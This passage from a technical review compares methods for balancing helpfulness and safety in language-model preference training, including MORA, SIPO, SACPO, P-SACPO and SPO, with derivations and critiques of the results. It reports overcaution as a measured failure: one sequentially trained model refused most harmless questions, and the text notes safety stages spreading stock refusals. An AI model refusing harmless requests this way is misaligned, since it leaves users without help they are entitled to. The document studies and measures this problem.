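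The new answers did not fully meet their definition. According to separate reward models, they were much safer than the safer originals on average, but slightly less helpful than the more helpful ones. The filter relies on the implicit rewards of models trained on the conflicting data, so its errors are not surprising. Even so, replacing the filter with a random choice of answers hurt the results more than skipping the criticism and revision did. When the researchers replaced the conflicting pairs with agreeing ones, SIPO brought no improvement, which supports their view that it works by resolving conflicts. They didn't test for over-refusal.

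### Writing prompts with two purposes

Huang and colleagues argue that the conflict arises because each prompt in the usual datasets calls for only one objective. In their view, better sampling or weighting can't fix this because the prompt itself rules out responses that serve the other objectives, so their method, MORA, rewrites the prompts.

The method starts with safety prompts on which the model's answers average below 3.5 out of 5 for helpfulness. A language model merges each prompt with a randomly chosen harmless request and writes four versions of the combination. One example combines a question about getting a neighbour's car illegally towed with a question about cognitive behavioural therapy. The model being trained then writes eight answers to each version. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labels each answer safe or unsafe, and a separate reward model scores its quality.

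MORA discards versions whose eight answers are all safe or all unsafe. It then picks the remaining version with the largest quality gap between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one, and uses those two answers as a preference pair. The resulting 5,856 pairs replaced the ordinary safety data in standard DPO training.

| Training data or method | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
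| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO, safety data only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| DPO, both kinds pooled | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| RSDPO-W | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| MORA | 96.54% | 79.13% |

RSDPO-W samples new answers from the model and pairs those with the largest difference in reward. MORA beat it on both measures, and also beat the models trained on a single objective at their own specialities. (The paper gives MORA's average as 86.67, but the two figures average 87.8.)

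The safety figure is the share of answers to AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmless. The same classifier had selected the training pairs, so the score partly measures how well the model learned to produce answers that this classifier labels harmless. The helpfulness figure comes from AlpacaEval, where a language model that the paper does not name graded the answers from 1 to 10. Without a test of harmless requests that look dangerous, the results can't rule out an increase in over-refusal.

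Rewriting the prompts seems to have improved the model's helpfulness, but it was probably not what made the model safe. In a preliminary experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the original prompts, sampled 16 answers to each, and built the safety pairs from those answers. A model trained on these pairs and helpfulness data from HelpSteer2 gave harmless answers 99.5% of the time, but its helpfulness win rate was only 54.4%. The benefit of rewriting may be smaller than the 25-point difference suggests, because training on HelpSteer2 alone also gave a win rate 9 points lower than training on UltraFeedback alone.

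### Is the trade-off an artefact of the data?

MORA's results support part of the claim. A model that sees only harmful requests during safety training can lower its loss by refusing everything. The merged prompts remove this shortcut, since the best answer declines the harmful half and answers the other. In the paper's example, a user asks how to balance the chemical equation for burning methane and how to make a bomb. The MORA model explains the equation and refuses to help with the bomb. This fits well with Bai and colleagues' suggestion that much of the conflict comes from misclassified requests, because the merged prompts train the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

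But the two halves of a merged prompt don't conflict. The instructions to the rewriting model require two independent requests and describe the goal as training for "Partial Refusal". Adding a bread recipe to the request for the address would give the model something it could safely answer, but it would still face the same choice between A, B and C for the rest. In that request, the useful information is also the dangerous information, and rewriting other prompts doesn't separate them.

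The evaluation can't detect this kind of conflict either, because it measures helpfulness on ordinary requests and safety on harmful ones. A model that classified every request correctly could score close to 100% on both without handling any hard cases. A better test would use dual-use requests and score each answer for both helpfulness and safety.

The paper's direct evidence that the prompts are to blame is also weak. Huang and colleagues sampled 16, 32 and then 64 answers per prompt and found that the distribution of helpfulness grades hardly changed. If the distribution covers all the sampled answers, this is expected, because drawing more answers from the same model doesn't change how good they are on average. On safety prompts, over 30% of answers got the lowest helpfulness grade, which the researchers call a severe alignment tax. However, they gave instructions to grade helpfulness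 without considering whether the content was illegal or dangerous, so a correct refusal would naturally get a low grade.

The trade-off between helpfulness and safety on standard benchmarks is thus partly an artefact, and developers can probably remove much of it. They still need a weight, a floor or a rule for requests that force a choice between the two.

### What each remedy costs

| Method | Additional computation compared with pooled DPO | Additional labels |
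|---|---|---|
| RACO | a separate gradient for each objective at every step, and several runs to choose $c$ | none |
| Adaptive reward weights | reinforcement learning, with a validation test at every step for the hypervolume method | a reward for each objective |
| SIPO | two DPO models, generation and revision of answers, then a second round of DPO | none, but existing pairs need both labels |
| MORA | at least 32 sampled answers for each pair it keeps | automatic labels from a classifier and a reward model |

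RACO's main drawback is the memory it needs, about 8 gigabytes at 16-bit precision for each additional gradient it stores for a 4-billion-parameter model. The best value of $c$ was 0.4 for instruction-tuned Qwen, 0.7 for instruction-tuned Gemma and 0.8 for both base models, so a developer can't simply copy it from another model. MORA had to sample at least 187,000 answers to build its 5,856 pairs, plus more for the prompts it discarded.

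A developer should first train on pooled data at several weights, which takes few resources and shows how severe the problem is. If the resulting models lose safety on plainly harmful requests, or refuse plainly harmless ones, collecting new data is more worthwhile. The first step is then to sample new answers from the current model, and merged prompts are worth adding if helpfulness suffers. SIPO suits datasets where many pairs contain two poor answers. Its filter would be more reliable if it used independent reward models instead of the models' own implicit rewards.

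Changing the update makes more sense when the data is fixed, for example because of licensing or because only experts can write the answers, and when the developer wants to weight the objectives very unequally. It can also be combined with better data, since RACO needs only a separate loss for each objective. The developer can avoid mixing the gradients by training on one objective at a time. OrthAlign, which a later section covers, does this while keeping each stage's updates from interfering with earlier ones.

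## Training on one objective after another

In sequential training, a developer runs DPO on one kind of preference pair, usually helpfulness, then continues training the resulting model on the other kind. The developer doesn't need to combine two gradients or find pairs that carry both labels. Wachi and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the second stage doesn't undo the first. Under those conditions, their method, SACPO (stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimisation), produces exactly the same policy as training on a weighted sum of both rewards, whichever objective comes first.

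### Why two stages can equal one

The proof rests on the rule that $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$. The best policy for helpfulness plus $\lambda$ times safety is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_H(x,y)}{\beta}\right) \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, r_S(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

After rescaling, the reference probability times the first exponential is $\pi_H$, the policy that training on helpfulness alone would give. Therefore

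$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_H(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_S(x,y)}{\beta/\lambda}\right).$$

This is the closed-form solution from the first section again, with $\pi_H$ as the reference model, safety as the only reward and $\beta/\lambda$ as the penalty. The second stage is therefore ordinary DPO on safety pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_H(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_H(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)\right].$$

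A larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty, which lets the second stage move the model further towards safety.

In the request for the acquaintance's address, a safety floor of 0 required a multiplier of 0.69 at $\beta = 1$. The penalty in the safety stage is then $1/0.69$, or about 1.45:

| Model | A (full instructions) | B (refusal) | C (safe partial answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
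| Helpfulness stage first | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| … then safety | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Safety stage first | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| … then helpfulness | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

The intermediate models are very different, but both orders end at the policy that the weighted sum gave earlier.

It may seem odd that the safety stage can preserve helpfulness without any helpfulness data. The reason is that its penalty already accounts for helpfulness. For a single prompt, the algebra from the first section gives

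$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_H] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z_H(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_H),$$

where $Z_H(x)$ is the normalising sum for the helpfulness reward. Each unit of KL divergence from $\pi_H$ costs exactly $\beta$ units of the helpfulness objective, so limiting the divergence limits the loss.

The developer must therefore replace the reference model between stages. If the safety stage is initialized from $\pi_H$ but keeps the original model as its reference, the optimum is the safety-only policy in the fourth row of the table, and the helpfulness stage affects only where the safety stage starts.

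The argument extends to further objectives, such as reducing political bias. Each gets its own stage, with the previous model as the reference and $\beta$ divided by that objective's multiplier. A developer can also start from a public model already trained for helpfulness. If the $\beta$ used in that training is unknown, the multiplier is too, but the developer can still try several penalties and measure the results.

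### What the proof leaves out

The result depends on using reverse KL as the penalty. Other measures of divergence give solutions without the exponential, so the effects of the two stages no longer simply multiply.

The proof also assumes that each stage reaches its optimum. Suppose the helpfulness stage stops when the implicit reward gaps are half as large as they should be, which in effect halves the weight on helpfulness. If the safety stage then reaches its optimum, the model will give responses A, B and C with probabilities of 0.21, 0.30 and 0.49. The model is safer than the developer intended, but it gives the bare refusal 30% of the time instead of 18%.

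If each pair has only one label, the DPO loss has no finite optimum, so the balance between helpfulness and safety depends on how long each stage runs as well as on the two penalties.

Limited data coverage is a separate problem, because DPO compares the model with its reference only on answers in the dataset. If the safety pairs contain no requests for recipes, the loss in the safety stage does not directly preserve the quality of the model's recipes.

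Wachi and colleagues derive one bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best achievable helpfulness objective and another on how far its average safety falls below the floor. Both bounds grow with the error in the learned helpfulness reward, with $\lambda$ times the error in the learned safety reward, and with the error in $\lambda$. More data reduces the reward errors, mainly for answers that resemble the training data.

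Both bounds grow exponentially with the combined error $\varepsilon$, through the factor $e^{2\varepsilon/\beta}$. An error of 0.5 gives a factor of about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. The bounds are useful for seeing which errors matter, but not for certifying that a particular model is safe. They also assume that both true rewards are linear in a shared set of features and that training finds the exact optimum for the learned rewards.

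### Results on Alpaca-7B

Wachi and colleagues tested SACPO on Alpaca-7B with the PKU-SafeRLHF data. They trained on helpfulness with $\beta = 0.1$, then on safety with penalties from 0.1 down to 0.01, which correspond to multipliers from 1 to 10. Each stage took about an hour on eight A100 GPUs. GPT-4 compared the models with Alpaca-7B, using the separate sets of benign and red-team prompts described earlier.

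| Training | Multiplier | Helpfulness win rate | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0 | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Helpfulness, then safety at 0.1 | 1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| Helpfulness, then safety at 0.05 | 2 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| Helpfulness, then safety at 0.025 | 4 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| Helpfulness, then safety at 0.01 | 10 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| Safety only at 0.01 | – | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| *Safe RLHF*, first round | moving | 59.6% | 69.2% |

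Changing the penalty in the safety stage shifts the balance between helpfulness and safety, as the theory predicts. At a multiplier of 4, the model is about as safe as the one trained only on safety, and it keeps roughly 60% of the helpfulness gained in the first stage. At 10, it is hardly distinguishable from the safety-only model, so the helpfulness stage had little lasting effect.

The model with a multiplier of 4 also beat the first-round *Safe RLHF* model, trained on the same data, by 9 points on helpfulness and 11 on safety. Neither lead is far outside the sampling error for 129 and 83 prompts, though both are in the same direction. The paper reports much smaller standard deviations, but these come from asking GPT-4 to score the same answers three times, so they don't reflect the choice of prompts or the variation between training runs.

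Training in stages also lets the developer change algorithms between stages. Wachi and colleagues tried Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs. KTO on helpfulness followed by DPO on safety worked well at a penalty of 0.025, with win rates of 72.5% and 78.9%. With DPO on helpfulness followed by KTO on safety, safety win rates stayed between 45% and 53% at every penalty, so the models were about as safe as Alpaca-7B.

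The researchers suspect that KTO doesn't suit safety training. The labels may also have contributed to the poor result. If the program marked the safer answer in each pair as desirable, training probably rewarded many unsafe answers, because the safer answer in PKU-SafeRLHF is often still unsafe. This problem affects DPO less because DPO uses only the comparison between the two answers.

Further tests used Llama 2 with HH-RLHF and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia with PKU-SafeRLHF. Helpfulness training made both models clearly less safe, but the safety stage then made them safer than they were before helpfulness training. Llama 2 lost a little helpfulness in the safety stage, while Pythia gained a little. The HH-RLHF result is useful because methods that need helpfulness and safety labels on the same pair can't use that dataset as it stands.

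### A test of order independence

Wachi and colleagues also trained on safety first, at a penalty of 0.01, and then on helpfulness at four penalties. They conclude that order makes little difference in general, apart from some unexplained gaps. But the theorem predicts equal results only when each objective keeps its own penalty in both orders, and just one pair of their models meets this condition:

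| Order | Helpfulness win rate | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness at 0.1, then safety at 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| Safety at 0.01, then helpfulness at 0.1 | 67.2% | 80.7% |

(The paper's results table labels the second model 0.05, but its list of settings implies 0.1.) The differences of 4.5 and 1.4 points are well within sampling error, so this pair supports the theorem. The test is an easy one, though, because safety dominates at these penalties and both models end up near the safety-only model.

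The most striking gap came from training on safety and then helpfulness, both at 0.01. This model won only 42.8% of helpfulness comparisons with Alpaca-7B, even though helpfulness training came last. Wachi and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the capacity to represent the ideal policy, or that DPO didn't find it. Either is possible, but the result provides little evidence about the effect of order because they never trained on helpfulness at 0.01 and then safety at 0.01. With such weak penalties in both stages, the model could drift far from Alpaca-7B in either order. GPT-4's safety verdicts also varied far more between repeats for this model than for any other, which suggests that some of its answers were strange.

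### Finding the multiplier by averaging models

SACPO doesn't specify a value for $\lambda$. *Safe RLHF* adjusts it during training, but Wachi and colleagues consider this impractical because repeated training is slow and measurements of a language model's safety are noisy. Their alternative, P-SACPO, trains only two models. The first is trained for helpfulness, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$. The second starts from the first and is trained further on safety with a deliberately high multiplier, $\bar\lambda$. The developer then takes a weighted average of the two models' parameters, with weight $q$ on the safer model, and looks for a $q$ that meets the safety floor.

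If the average were taken over log-probabilities, the method would be exact:

$$\pi_H^{\,1-q}\;\pi_{H+\bar\lambda S}^{\,q} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_H + q\bar\lambda\, r_S}{\beta}\right).$$

The mixture is the optimal policy for a multiplier of $q\bar\lambda$. In the address example, with $\bar\lambda = 2$, a share of $q = 0.345$ gives the required multiplier of 0.69. Averaging the two models' parameters only approximates this mixture, and it works best when the models are close together, as they should be when one is trained starting from the other.

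| Share of the safer model | Helpfulness win rate | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79.8% | 54.5% |
| 50% | 78.7% | 65.1% |
| 75% | 76.4% | 76.8% |

With $\bar\lambda = 10$, a share of 25% should correspond to a multiplier of 2.5. But the averaged model at that share was much less safe than the models trained directly at 2 and 4, so a developer can't infer the multiplier from the share and has to measure safety at each setting. The averaged models still did well, and the one at 75% beat the model trained directly at a multiplier of 2 on both objectives. According to the theory, averaging shouldn't beat direct training at the right multiplier, but it may cancel some of the errors that each training run introduces.

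Starting both models from the same helpfulness stage also seems to matter. Wachi and colleagues averaged a helpfulness-only model and a separately trained safety-only model in equal shares. The averaged model had win rates of 75.9% on helpfulness and 61.7% on safety, both slightly below P-SACPO's.

P-SACPO takes little compute because trying a new balance requires only averaging model weights and evaluating the result, with no further training. The evaluation is the harder step, because 83 red-team prompts are barely enough to distinguish a share of 50% from one of 75%. Choosing $q$ to meet a floor therefore requires a much larger test set.

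### Adding a constraint on the earlier objective

SACPO relies on the KL penalty alone to protect the first stage. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, add explicit protection. Their method, SPO, trains the first stage with ordinary DPO. In the second, it maximises the new reward while limiting the divergence from the first-stage model and keeping the average of the earlier reward above a threshold. Moving this last constraint into the objective with a price $\alpha$ gives

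$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\, r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_1$ is the first-stage model and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the earlier and the new reward. No reward model is needed for $r_1$, because $\pi_1$ already contains it as an implicit reward. If $y_w$ is the better answer on the new objective, the first model's reward margin for the pair is

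$$m_1 = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Solving for $r_2$ and inserting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m_2 - \alpha\, m_1)\big],$$

where $m_2$ is the reward margin of the model in training, measured against $\pi_1$. SPO is therefore DPO with a target margin of $\alpha m_1$, much like MODPO. The factor that scales each update is $\sigma(\alpha m_1 - m_2)$. If both objectives favour the same answer, $m_1$ is positive and the update grows. If they disagree, $m_1$ is negative and the update shrinks.

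In the address example, when helpfulness is trained first, $m_1$ is −1 for the safety pair "C over A" and −2 for "B over A". At $\alpha = 1$, the pairs' starting factors are 0.27 and 0.12, as in the MODPO example. Lou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, which gives 0.48 and 0.45, compared with 0.50 for both pairs in plain DPO. First-stage margins can be much larger in real training. At $m_1 = -10$, the factor would start at 0.27 even with $\alpha = 0.1$.

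For more than two stages, the new reward is whatever remains after subtracting the earlier ones. With the same $\alpha$ for every earlier objective, and $\ell_k$ standing for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_k/\pi_{k-1})$ from stage $k$, it is

$$r_n = \beta\,\big[\ell_n - \alpha\,\ell_{n-1} - \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{n-2} - \dots - \alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-2}\,\ell_1\big],$$

up to a term that depends only on the prompt. For a third stage at $\alpha = 0.1$, the program subtracts 0.1 times the second stage's implicit reward and 0.09 times the first stage's. It can store the earlier models' log-probabilities, so it doesn't have to run those models throughout training. When a new stage brings new pairs, each earlier model has to score them once.

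### How much the constraint changes the target

The following is an inference from the formulas in the two papers. At the exact optimum, $\pi_1$ is proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(r_1/\beta)$. Substituting this into SPO's solution gives

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)\, r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Plain sequential DPO with the same $\beta$ in both stages gives each reward a weight of 1. SPO's only change is to raise the weight on the earlier reward to $1+\alpha$, or 1.1 in its experiments. In the address example at $\beta = 1$, this raises the probability of A from 0.17 to 0.18 and lowers that of B from 0.22 to 0.20. A developer could give plain sequential DPO the same optimum by lowering the first stage's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.091.

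With more stages, the earliest objective gets the largest total weight, despite the shrinking coefficients in the formula for $r_n$, because each stage's log-ratio also includes a share of all the earlier rewards. Summing the log-ratios gives the first of $n$ objectives a total weight of $1 + (n-1)\alpha$. After four stages at $\alpha = 0.1$, the weights from first to last are 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0.

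If both methods reached their optimum, they would produce nearly the same model. Any large difference in an experiment must therefore come from training that did not reach the optimum.

### SPO against plain sequential DPO

Lou and colleagues found large differences between SPO and plain sequential DPO. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, with $\beta = 0.1$ in every stage. For the main experiments, they added refusals, which are completely safe but completely unhelpful, to the data to make the two objectives conflict more. GPT-4 scored each pair of answers in both orders. The table shows how often SPO won on two sets of helpfulness prompts (HH-helpful and AlpacaEval) and two sets of safety prompts (HH-harmless and SafeRLHF).

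| Model and data | First stage | HH-helpful | AlpacaEval | HH-harmless | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, refusals added | helpfulness | 81.5% | 78.0% | 41.9% | 40.5% |
| 13B, refusals added | helpfulness | 81.5% | 81.5% | 57.5% | 54.3% |
| 7B, original data | safety | 53.1% | 56.3% | 76.9% | 76.2% |

In the first row, SPO was much more helpful and somewhat less safe. Neither model is better on both objectives, so this result doesn't show that SPO moved the Pareto front outwards. A plain second stage with a stronger penalty would also have given up some safety for helpfulness. Lou and colleagues kept $\beta$ fixed, so their results don't show whether a stronger penalty would have done as well as SPO.

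A refusal test does show that the constraint prevented a serious failure, the refusal of harmless questions. The researchers took 200 harmless questions from AlpacaEval and extended the 7B safety stage to five epochs (passes through the data). The plain sequential model refused 62.5% of the questions after one epoch, 30.5% after two and 46% after five. SPO refused none at any point. Much of the plain model's lead on safety prompts in the first row may therefore come from refusing almost everything that looked risky, including requests it should have answered.

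The plain sequential model may also have been an unusually weak baseline. On HH-helpful, SPO won 64.6% of comparisons against a model trained only on safety, but 81.5% against the plain sequential model. The model trained first on helpfulness therefore appears to be less helpful than the one with no helpfulness training, which would be unexpected if training order did not matter. During the second stage, the sequential model seems to have collapsed into stock refusals instead of settling near the joint optimum.

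SPO won on both objectives at 13B, which looks better than the 7B result, but its 57.5% on the safety prompts is weak evidence that it was safer. GPT-4's final score on those prompts averaged safety with understanding of the user's intent and quality of language. Lou and colleagues report that the plain 13B model always gave extremely simple, harmless answers, which would lose marks on intent and language. SPO also scored lower on harmlessness when they measured the models with reward and cost models during training.

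The third row is more encouraging because SPO, with the original data and safety training first, preserved safety much better than plain sequential DPO and was also slightly more helpful. This setup is closer to what most developers would face, since they would rarely add refusals to make training harder.

Raising $\alpha$ moved the 7B model towards helpfulness and away from safety, as expected from the weights. Lou and colleagues also suggest adjusting $\alpha$ during training to keep the earlier reward near a chosen level, as *Safe RLHF* does with its multiplier.

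Plain sequential training failed badly in an artificial experiment with four objectives. Each objective rewarded a different marker in the answer, so one answer could satisfy all four. After four stages, the plain model used the last marker in 99.7% of its answers and the other three in 10.7%, 1.3% and none. The SPO model included all four in half of its answers. With exact training, neither method should have lost any of the objectives. Much of the loss probably came from poor coverage, because the other markers appeared in only about 10% of the answers used at each stage. On HelpSteer2, with four real objectives, SPO won between 55% and 58% of comparisons on the first three and 49.4% on the last.

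Results from another group are closer to the theoretical prediction. In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3 on safety and helpfulness, once with DPO and once with SPO. Both models gave harmless answers about 71% of the time, and their helpfulness win rates were 60.2% and 61.2%. When truthfulness was added as a third objective, after safety and helpfulness, SPO was safer than DPO but less truthful on both base models and both sets of helpfulness data. In one Mistral experiment, the SPO model gave harmless answers 68.1% of the time, compared with 27.1% for DPO, but its truthfulness score was 61.6, compared with 66.6. If the DPO baseline was also trained sequentially, as the paper implies, SPO better preserved the first objective but was less effective on the last.

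### Choosing the order, penalties and stopping points

In theory the order doesn't matter, so practical considerations can decide it. Imperfect training tends to favour the most recent objective, which is an argument for putting the more important one last. Putting safety last also lets the developer train several versions from one helpful model, each with a different penalty. But if the safety data is full of stock refusals, a final safety stage can spread them to harmless requests. Measurements from 2026, which the next section examines, are mixed. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that safety gains mostly survived later helpfulness training but helpfulness gains rarely survived safety training, while Bhandari and colleagues found that the effect varied with the objectives.

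The ratio of the two penalties sets the balance between helpfulness and safety. If helpfulness training uses $\beta_H$ and safety training uses $\beta_S$, the multiplier on the safety reward is $\beta_H/\beta_S$. Using the same $\beta$ for both sets the multiplier to 1, but that isn't necessarily a neutral choice, because its effect depends on the scale of the two rewards. Halving both penalties keeps the balance and lets the model drift further from the original.

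A developer who has reward models can calculate the multiplier in advance, as MoCAN does, and divide $\beta_H$ by it to get the penalty for the safety stage. Without reward models, it is reasonable to start by searching a tenfold range of penalties, as in the Alpaca-7B experiments. If the first objective still deteriorates too much, SPO is worth trying. It should be compared with plain sequential DPO at several second-stage penalties, because changing $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.1 is in theory a small adjustment.

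The first stage should run until its measured gains level off, because stopping sooner reduces that objective's weight in the final model. During the second stage, the developer should regularly sample answers and track helpfulness, safety and refusals of harmless requests. Checking once per epoch is too infrequent, since in the test by Lou and colleagues, the plain sequential model was already refusing most harmless questions by the end of its first epoch of safety training. The second stage can stop when the model meets the safety floor, even if the loss is still falling.

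The developer should keep the original model and the final model from each stage. The first-stage model is the reference for the second stage, one of the two models that P-SACPO averages, and the place to restart if the second stage goes wrong. SPO also needs the original model to compute the first-stage margins. Several checkpoints from partway through the second stage are worth keeping too, because the best balance may come before the end. If training changes only a small set of added parameters, as in the SPO experiments, storing them all takes little space. The developer should also record each checkpoint's reference model, penalty and number of training steps, because the multiplier can't be recovered from the parameters alone.

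## What later training does to earlier objectives

Models often score lower on their first objective after a second stage of DPO trains them on another. Researchers call this drop "degradation" or "forgetting". In theory, the second stage adds the new objective without erasing the first, and the order of the stages makes no difference.

Some decline on the earlier objective is consistent with the theory. Wachi and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the first reward keeps its weight in the combined target, but the model's score on that reward can still fall. In the request for the acquaintance's address, the policy trained only on helpfulness has an average helpfulness of 1.74. The average falls to 1.15 after a perfect safety stage with a floor of 0, because the most helpful answer is also the dangerous one.

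Several things could make the loss larger than the theory predicts:

- Finite data. A few thousand safety pairs leave many ways to fit the labels, and some of them also make ordinary answers worse.
- Prompts the second stage never sees. This is the coverage problem from the previous section.
- Unequal signal strength. If one objective's labels are much easier to learn, its reward margins can grow large enough to swamp the other's.
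- Opposing gradients. Each update that improves the new objective may directly worsen the old one.

### Two stages on four datasets

Bhandari and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on two objectives in sequence, in both orders, using the four datasets from the cross-tests in an earlier section. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices, which here had about 1% as many parameters as the model. Each stage was one pass through the data at $\beta = 0.3$, with the previous stage's model as the reference. For evaluation, they measured every margin against the original model so that margins could be compared between stages.

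| Dataset | Trained first, then second | Margin on the first objective, before and after stage two | Accuracy on the first objective, before and after stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | safety, helpfulness | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | helpfulness, safety | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity, coherence | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence, verbosity | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
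| PKU-SafeRLHF | safety, helpfulness | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpfulness, safety | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | instruction-following, honesty | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | honesty, instruction-following | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, safety training removed 68.8% of the helpfulness margin, while helpfulness training removed only 23.6% of the safety margin. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety margin rose during helpfulness training. On UltraFeedback, training on either objective improved the other, regardless of order. No objective fell below the original model's level.

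### Adding up the separate effects

The same figures can be used to test the theory directly, though the paper doesn't do this. If both stages use the same $\beta$, the theorem predicts that their effects on any pair add together. The final helpfulness margin should then equal the helpfulness margin after helpfulness training alone plus the helpfulness margin after safety training alone. On HH-RLHF, these are 0.73 and −0.51, which sum to 0.22. The measured margin after both stages was 0.23.

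| Dataset | Objective | Sum of the separate effects | Measured when trained first | Measured when trained second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | safety | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HH-RLHF | helpfulness | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | safety | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpfulness | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
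| UltraFeedback | instruction-following | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
| UltraFeedback | honesty | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

Thirteen of the sixteen measured margins are within 15% of the sum, and all are within 27%. The 68.8% fall therefore looks more like the result of a conflict already in the data than like forgetting. Safety training on HH-RLHF pushes against the helpfulness labels by about the same amount whether it comes first or second.

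This agreement doesn't prove that training reached the optimum, because the effects of the two stages would also add up if each stage changed the model only slightly. It also doesn't explain why safety training affects the helpfulness pairs. The less helpful answers in those pairs may be safer, or the model may have learned a general caution that it applies to harmless requests. Asking annotators to judge the safety of a few hundred helpfulness pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

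Training order made little difference to the final models, whose accuracy on each objective differed by at most 3.8 percentage points between the two orders. On both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, training on safety first gave slightly higher accuracy on both objectives, but these differences are too small to rely on with 1,000 test pairs and one training run per order.

Signal strength mainly affects how large a loss is relative to the margin. A loss of 0.5 would remove less than 4% of a safety margin of 14 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but most of a margin of 0.73. Plaut found that helpfulness gains were more fragile than safety gains, which would fit this pattern if the safety signal was also stronger in that experiment.

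### When the average improves and most pairs don't

In the PKU-SafeRLHF run that ended with safety, the average helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23 while accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. The average can rise while accuracy falls if a few pairs gain a lot. Suppose seven of ten pairs start with a margin of 1 and three with −0.5, for an average of 0.55 and an accuracy of 70%. Safety training then raises two of the seven to 7, because their more helpful answer is also much safer. Of the other five, four drop to 0.2 and one drops to −0.5. The average is now 1.28, but accuracy is 60%.

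Something similar probably happened in the real data. Safety training alone gave an average margin of 0.76 on the helpfulness pairs but an accuracy of only 51.4%. A developer who tracked only the average margin would have recorded an improvement in helpfulness.

Bhandari and colleagues also examined how the changes varied across the first objective's test pairs. They divided the pairs into quarters by how strongly the stage-one model favoured the better answer, measured as the gap in average log-probability per token. The next table shows the average change in this gap during stage two for each quarter, so negative numbers mean degradation.

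| Dataset and order | Least confident quarter | Second | Third | Most confident quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness then safety | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safety then helpfulness | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 |
| UltraFeedback, instruction-following then honesty | +0.106 | +0.104 | +0.240 | +0.805 |

The largest changes, both losses and gains, came in the pairs where the model's preference was strongest. However, the sorting uses the model's raw preference, not how far that preference had moved from the original model's. The top quarter therefore includes pairs that the original model already ranked correctly, so a loss there isn't necessarily a loss of something the model learned in stage one.

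The share of pairs that improved also varied widely. It was 39.3% for helpfulness in the first row and 71.8% for safety in the second. On HelpSteer2, 60.9% of the verbosity pairs improved on the per-token measure during coherence training, although the ordinary margin and the accuracy both fell. The per-token measure and the ordinary margin treat length differently, which matters a lot when the objective is verbosity.

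### Do the gradients oppose each other?

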